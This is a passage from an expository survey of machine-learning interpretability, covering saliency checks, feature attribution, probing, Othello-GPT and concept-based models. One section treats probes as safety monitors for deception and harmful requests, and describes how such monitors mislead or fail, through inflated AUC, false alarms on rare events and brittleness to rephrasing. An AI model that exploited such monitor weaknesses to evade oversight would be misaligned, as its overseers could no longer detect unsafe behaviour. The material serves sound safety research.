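Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a method that works correctly might still produce matching maps, highlighting the digit for both a trained network and a random one.

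They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they divided objects into two groups, placed a photograph from each group side by side, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. When the image showed an espresso from the first group beside a baboon from the second, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the maps for trained and random networks again differed.

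So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, which is a good reason not to reject it outright. But it doesn't help with an ordinary photograph of a bird, where the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity checks may be too weak to show which saliency methods are better, and they don't claim to have vindicated guided backpropagation.

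The verdict on Integrated Gradients depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the weight-randomisation test on Inception with and without the step that multiplies by the input. Leaving out that step roughly halved the maps' structural similarity before and after randomisation, as measured by comparing local patterns in the images. The signed rank correlation was near zero either way. Integrated Gradients would therefore fail the test for a researcher who cares how the map looks but pass for one who cares about the signed ranking of pixels. Since people mostly look at the maps, structural similarity seems more relevant to the danger Adebayo and colleagues were worried about.

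### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the raw numbers did, because they knew the methods used different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

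Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole patches of the image or single pixels. For patches, the rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. For pixels, the correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

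Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the gradient is a rate of change and Integrated Gradients is a share of a total. They can differ without either being wrong, as they do for *x₁ · x₂²*. On data about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

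In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts in their own work. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples are small, but the participants had more experience with these tools than most loan officers do.

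### What a complete set of scores can't tell you

An applicant who asks what led to a refusal often wants to know what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing at identifying what to change.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose its output is 0.2 for the reference applicant and 0.6 for the real applicant. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at 0.4, however the output changes in between. If the output rises steadily as the feature increases from the reference value to the applicant's, a slightly higher value would help the applicant. If the output rises to 0.8 and is falling when the feature reaches the applicant's value, a slightly higher value would hurt. Linearity extends the problem to models with many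 features, because it requires a feature that doesn't interact with the others to get the score it would get on its own.

The theorem covers any two ways a model might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying flat. Someone who sees only the scores has to decide which way the model responds. In the worst case, their accuracy on one kind of model plus their accuracy on the other can't exceed 1, the same total they would get by tossing a coin.

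Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously within some neighbourhood of its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

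The theorem doesn't cover linear models, whose scores do reveal how the model behaves. It also doesn't rule out using the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes to the input, since the gradient measures the effect of those changes. And because the theorem is a worst-case result, networks trained on real data may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

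People can also query the model directly. If the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, the bank can enter a higher income and see. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a model responds to a group of ten pixels could take about 20,000 queries, assuming a limit on how sharply its output can change. By the same formula, five queries would be enough for a single feature.

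I think this weakens the case for attribution more than the sanity checks do, because it applies to methods that satisfy the axioms. The scores correctly divide the gap between the applicant and the baseline under the bank's chosen rule, but the applicant can't tell from them what to do next.

### Correlated features

Another impossibility result applies when a bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the importance of features in a given model, a stable one stays the same when the bank retrains the model, and a complete one puts one feature above the other in every pair. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up to a total.

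Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Training with one random seed might produce a model that relies more on income, and another seed might produce an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so whichever input it puts first, it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof assumes only that training can produce models with opposite rankings, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in the proof-checking language Lean.

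The problem seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are perfectly interchangeable, each is equally likely to rank above the other. Income and the debt ratio aren't quite interchangeable, so one could be more likely to rank higher.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when features are interchangeable, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for credit risk in general. It helps the applicant less, because the bank refused the loan using one model, which may well have relied on income.

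### Attribution on language models

A language model receives each token as a vector. Integrated Gradients scores every number in the vector, usually against a baseline of zeros, and the researcher adds these scores up to get one per token. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that this changes the result of the sanity checks. When they randomised the weights of BERT, an early transformer they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the word scores soon bore little resemblance to the originals. They suggest that positive and negative scores within each vector cancel out, so the input doesn't show through in the totals as it does in image explanations. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a 2021 study of a small classifier.

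Current models write long answers, and each token is a separate prediction with its own set of scores. Researchers can score the prompt's effect on one chosen token or on the probability of the whole answer, for example to find out which passage of a document the model relied on. The problems with baselines and interactions remain, and a baseline vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any word.

Circuit researchers use the same formulas on activations inside the model. To study "The film was not good", they might take "The film was very good" as the baseline and multiply each activation's difference between the two sentences by its gradient. This estimates how patching each component would change the output, without a separate experiment for each one. The estimate can fail where the gradient is flat, as it can for inputs, so researchers sometimes average the gradient over points between the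 two activations, as in Integrated Gradients, or patch the most promising components to check.

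## Probing: an explanation says what information a model holds

Researchers will find it hard to study how a model uses grammar, or the difference between true and false statements, until they know whether the model represents them and in which layers. A probe tests this against labels that people wrote beforehand. Saliency researchers had no correct answers to check their explanations against, so some turned to axioms.

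### Training and scoring a probe

Early probing studies used large collections of sentences that linguists had labelled by hand. One of the best-known collections, the Penn Treebank, marks every word with one of 45 parts of speech. Language researchers wanted to know whether networks trained only on raw text had learned the same categories.

To find out, a researcher runs the labelled sentences through the finished model, leaves its weights alone, and records the activation vector at each word in one layer. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict each word's label from its vector. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

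*probabilities of the labels = softmax(Ah + b)*

Here *h* is the activation vector, and training sets *A* and *b*. Softmax turns the scores, one per label, into probabilities that add up to 1. A multilayer probe first passes *h* through one or more hidden layers, so it can pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences left out of its training, which means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Training and scoring a probe at every layer shows where the property is easiest to read. The probe gets one word's vector at a time, so to label "love" as a noun in "love is blind", it needs that vector to contain information about the neighbouring words.

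Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing papers found local properties of the text in a model's lower layers, which matched the order of steps in older language-processing software.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy reflects what the model has learned or what the probe itself has learned. Activations usually preserve which word the model was given, so a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and do well even if the model has learned no grammar.

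Their remedy was the control task. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined:

*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

They ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that was already being overtaken by transformers.

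| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real grammar task but by 21.6 points on the nonsense task, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the usual precaution, didn't reliably help.

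Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because word identity was easier to read there.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity and take a high value to mean that the model genuinely encodes the property. That slightly overstates what a high value shows, because the control catches only one kind of shortcut, memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that activations contain nothing to help a probe predict random labels. A control tag depends only on the word, which the activations contain, so the control score partly reflects the model as well.

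### Whether a simple probe is better

A more radical objection came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, who denied that a probe could be too good. They defined the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

*I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)*

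*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the activations are known, and *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but a probe's average prediction loss is never lower than its true value, so the best available probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, restricting a probe to stop it from learning the task makes no sense, because learning the task is the same as finding the information.

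Pimentel and colleagues applied this to a multilingual version of BERT and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced this to 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors reduced it to 0.39, so context contributed only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than fastText. The part of speech of most words is not very ambiguous, so this task is a poor test of what information about context a model holds.

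Under their theory, a model can't add information about a sentence's grammar, because it computes its activations from the sentence. If no two sentences produce identical activations, it doesn't lose any either. The activations of BERT, or of any other such model, then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about English and nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure how easy the information is to extract, but they didn't propose a way to do it.

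Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had offered one a month earlier. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels and *t₁* labels in the first batch, the length of the message is:

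*codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next batch | probe trained so far)*

The message is short if the activations follow a clear rule, which the probe learns from the early batches, and long if the probe has to memorise, however accurate it eventually becomes.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the message took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet they needed the longer message. Eight of the ten probe designs they tried on these vectors were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter message for them.

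Pimentel and colleagues would choose the most accurate probe whatever its size, while Voita and Titov would allow any probe but penalize the effort it takes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position, trading accuracy off against simplicity, since a researcher can game either one alone. Some penalty for effort seems right when the goal is to understand a model, because the model's own later layers have limited capacity and may be unable to use information that only an elaborate decoder could recover.

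The argument continued into 2026. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some simple part of the input already predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it:

*share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the quantity. The share recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score does not show that the model had lost information about the quantity.

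### Information that is present but unused

A model may also hold information it never uses, and better scoring can't fix this problem. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case in which they knew a property was useless. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help tell the answers apart. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

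A probe then recovered tense equally well from both. For one design, its accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, in networks trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy for the same design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe can therefore detect information that is left over from earlier training and irrelevant to the current task.

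The natural next step was to remove the information and see what happened. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, found the directions it relied on, and deleted them. For a single direction *w* of length 1, deletion means:

*h′ = h − (h · w) w*

They trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Since deleting any directions does some damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions as a comparison.

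| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

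The phrase result is the clearest example of encoded but unused information. A probe could detect quite well where phrases began, yet BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Part of speech mattered more, especially for small grammatical words. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting part of speech cut its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but from 43% to 34% on nouns.

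The last row is the weakest evidence, despite its dramatic result. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and deleting as many random directions did almost as much damage.

Removal is also limited because it takes out only what a linear probe can find, and it can take out correlated properties along with the intended one. Elazar and colleagues checked for this loss of correlated properties by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output stage. This restored accuracy when part of speech had been removed, but only to 73.8% when grammatical relations had been removed, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

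Researchers often use a quicker version that deletes only the one direction a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this doesn't remove the information. Suppose a model stores the same value twice and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, retrained probes recovered their original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

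The size of the performance drop after such a deletion therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the property. When Jiang deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had, removing information that had looked irrelevant cut the accuracy of two pre-trained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. Deleting the property also did the most damage at a different layer from the one where a probe read it best.

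### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to connect a probe to a model's behaviour is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of the board game Othello, each written only as a list of the squares played. In Othello, a new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the player's colour, so a square can change colour many times. The researchers never gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

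They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained copy of the network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this board by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It also reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't just have been recalling familiar positions.

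Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that this conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and it tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding one vector at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

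A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong property. The Othello work also gives some support to Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple probes, since the powerful probe succeeded without revealing how the model organised the board. Garg has since re-tested the Othello claims against a floor computed from the list of moves. The "mine" and "yours" result held up, but the linear probe for black and white fell below the floor.

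The board representation doesn't account for everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it completed the board. Editing the board representation in those positions still changed the model's moves, so they suspect that the model combines the board with some shortcut for crowded positions.

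*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello study with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence for a learned board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead examined how models extrapolate from a small amount of new data. In Othello, their extrapolations tended to depend on the set of legal next moves rather than on the board itself. These findings can both be true, because the interventions show that the board affects which moves the model predicts, but not that the model would rely on it when learning something new.

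### Probes as monitors

Researchers have since used probes as safety monitors for language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes detect high-stakes conversations and signs of deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that process the text. Probes save computation by using activations the model already produces, rather than running a second language model over the whole output. Newer designs add attention or running averages, and some take the output of sparse autoencoders as input.

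The two objections that shaped academic probing matter much less when a probe is used as a monitor, because a monitor only has to predict. If activations in some layer reliably signal that a user wants help making a weapon, an operator can block the answer whether or not the model uses that signal. It also doesn't matter much if the probe has learned the task itself, because the operator isn't trying to show what information the model holds.

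High prediction scores can mislead, though. Researchers often score a monitor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents, cites a case in which an AUC of 0.998 didn't show that the monitor had identified malicious content. In another case, a predictor scored 0.94, but acting on its warnings could make agents succeed less often.

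Reliable alarms are even harder to build when the event is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful request but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 100 would be real.

Operators still have a practical reason to ask what a probe responds to. A probe that responds to the wording of its training examples may fail when users phrase things differently, and an update to the model can make any monitor out of date. But a monitor can keep working in both cases without explaining the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore treats any advantage from reading activations as predictive value only, not as evidence that the model has a matching internal state that drives its behaviour.

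## Concept-based methods: an explanation uses the terms people use

An eye doctor who grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, looks for signs such as aneurysms and laser scars. The doctor can't tell from a map of important pixels which of these signs a model relied on, and a list of active neurons is even less useful. The strongest argument for concept-based explanations is that doctors and auditors can only check an explanation in terms they already use.

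Kim and colleagues tried this on a model that grades retinopathy from 0 to 4 and often misclassified level 1 as level 2. Their concept score showed that a kind of aneurysm typical of level 2 also pushed the model towards level 1. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1.

Many researchers find concept-based explanations appealing. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31%, though that share includes papers on sparse autoencoders.

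### From named neurons to concept directions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early approach that names single units in a network after concepts. Researchers run the network on pictures in which people have marked objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. They compare the regions where a unit is most active with the marked regions, and name the unit after the concept that overlaps best. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that single units match concepts significantly better than they would if the choice of units were arbitrary.

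Kim and colleagues' Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) represents a concept with a direction instead of a unit, and also measures that direction's effect on the output. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a user trains a linear probe at one layer to separate photographs of striped things from random ones. In one experiment, thirty examples of a concept were enough.

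The probe's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept direction *v* is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the striped examples. For a zebra photograph *x*, let *a(x)* be its activations at that layer and *h* the "zebra" logit that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of the logit to stripes is its directional derivative along *v*:

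*S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v*

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this sensitivity is positive:

*TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)*

Suppose the layer has only two activations. They average (5, 6) for striped photographs and (2, 2) for random ones. The simplest way to get a concept direction is to subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. Here are made-up gradients for four zebra photographs:

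| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.5 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows its average score differs from the neutral value of 0.5. Another version of the test compares the concept's scores with those of random directions. In one layer, dots seemed important for recognising zebras, but the test ruled them out.

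The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them, varying how accurate the captions were for each network. They then removed the captions to see how well each network did with the picture alone. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched what each network had relied on. People who looked at saliency maps of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

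### Different examples, different explanations

Real concepts are harder to isolate than a caption, and the explanation can depend on which examples the user has. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using two standard collections of labelled pictures. Network dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. One neuron was named "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second.

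Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the TCAV directions for 32 concepts. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the classifiers used to find them separated the concepts reasonably well. They recommend choosing examples that resemble the model's training data, which should help, but the user still has to decide which examples to use.

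They also found that the concepts in an explanation can be harder to learn than the class they explain. One explanation of the "bathroom" class used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a model to learn than "bathroom". If a network can recognise bathrooms more easily than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by finding the toilet first.

The choice of random photographs can change the TCAV score even when the concept examples stay the same. Suppose a second random batch in the zebra example averages (3.6, 1.2). The direction becomes (0.28, 0.96), the sensitivity for photograph 2 changes from 0.2 to −0.2, and the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

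*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that using more random examples doesn't always make TCAV scores more stable. With *N* random examples, the variance of the concept direction shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops shrinking because some inputs have sensitivities close to zero that keep changing sign. Averaging the score over several independent runs reduces its variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs. Someone with 2,000 random photographs should therefore get a more stable score by splitting them into batches and averaging the results than by using them all at once.

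Averaging makes the score stable, but the direction may still not mean what its label suggests. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that a direction labelled "striped" can also encode "red", or can represent stripes on only one side of the image. They re-examined a published use of TCAV in skin cancer diagnosis and found that overlapping concepts made the results uninterpretable. They still think the method is worth using if researchers test several layers, compare related concepts and check whether location matters. Those checks depend on researchers thinking of the right related concept to compare.

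### Building the concepts into the model

Another response is to stop searching for concepts in a finished network and train the network to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two parts. The first part, *g*, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part, *f*, predicts the answer from that list alone:

*ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)*

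"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes one model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Each model was trained in three ways and compared with a standard network.

| Model | Training | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | *f* learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
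| Sequential | *f* learns from *g*'s predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | *f* and *g* learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts didn't make the model less accurate on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by a few percentage points. With concepts, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that one value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this, correcting two concepts cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

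The best-known general argument for this approach comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation of a black box is in effect a second, simpler model. If it always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box, and if it doesn't, it misdescribes how the black box decided some people's cases. Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially on data with meaningful variables such as a person's age or criminal record.

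This argument is strong against explanations meant to imitate a whole model, but weaker against TCAV, which only measures how sensitive a model's predictions for one class are to one concept.

Concept bottleneck models also meet Rudin's standard only in part. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one whose decision logic is explicit by design and simple enough for a person to follow. The part of a bottleneck model that makes predictions from concepts can be that simple, but the part that detects the concepts is an ordinary deep network. A radiologist can see how "bone spur" affects the grade, but not why the model detected a bone spur.

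### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck is supposed to let only the concepts through. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training models to grade X-rays using one concept each. A model given the true value of the tenth concept had an error of 0.80. A jointly trained model using the same concept had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 achieved by joint training with all ten concepts. The jointly trained model's value for the tenth concept must have carried a lot of other information about the X-ray, an effect researchers call leakage.

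Joint training encourages leakage because the model can lower its error by passing extra information through its concept predictions. The independent model showed little sign of leakage, with an error of 0.79. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concept predictor was trained without the final task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was always no, so these concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the predicted probabilities still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities varied slightly with the shape of each digit, and the second network had learned to use the differences.

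*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a model to predict concepts accurately encourages sufficiency but not minimality. Rounding each concept to yes or no removes much of the extra information, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together contain more information about the digits than expected.

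*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody put "scales" on the list. Espinosa Zarlenga gave two bird models only 22 attributes. The model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. The other had 500 additional unnamed units, and its training penalised mistakes made when all the named concepts had their true values. It identified 73.3% correctly, predicted the named concepts about as accurately as the first model, and still improved when someone corrected those predictions. For a typical species, about four of the five units it weighted most heavily were the same as in the model without leakage.

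This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Still, someone who reads only the 22 concepts doesn't know everything that went into the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and points out that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. But in a model without leakage, the named concepts at least determine the final answer. That might well be worth some loss of accuracy to an auditor, though probably not to a birdwatcher.

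Measuring leakage doesn't settle the question either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Concepts read from the wrong place

A model may also base a concept on the wrong part of the image. This problem is separate from leakage, which concerns what the concept passes on to the rest of the model. In Margeloiu and colleagues' results, the saliency map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. They acknowledge that the saliency methods could be at fault.

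Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this more directly by blacking out parts of the photographs. Covering the part of the bird that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. When a bird's tail was hidden, the model still predicted the tail's colour from the head and body.

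The training data probably encouraged this. To remove noise from the labels, Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so a model that recognised the species from the head could predict the tail's attributes correctly without using the tail. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions more consistent. Newer bottleneck designs didn't solve the problem on the bird photographs.

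Bottleneck models may use the wrong part of the bird, but Koh and colleagues' results suggest that using concepts can still make them rely less on the background, which is a worse shortcut. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and then switched the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with about 48% for the joint and independent bottleneck models.

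### Whose concepts count

All these methods start from a list of human words, but a network's categories may not match them. Kim and colleagues described the network and its users as working in different vector spaces, and an interpretation as a translation from one to the other. They expected the translation to be imperfect, since it may leave out part of what the network represents and can't cover every human concept.

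Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people, but they conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises well. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if this is false. The conjecture doesn't require the network's concepts to have names already. Sparse autoencoders, for example, find units that people name afterwards.

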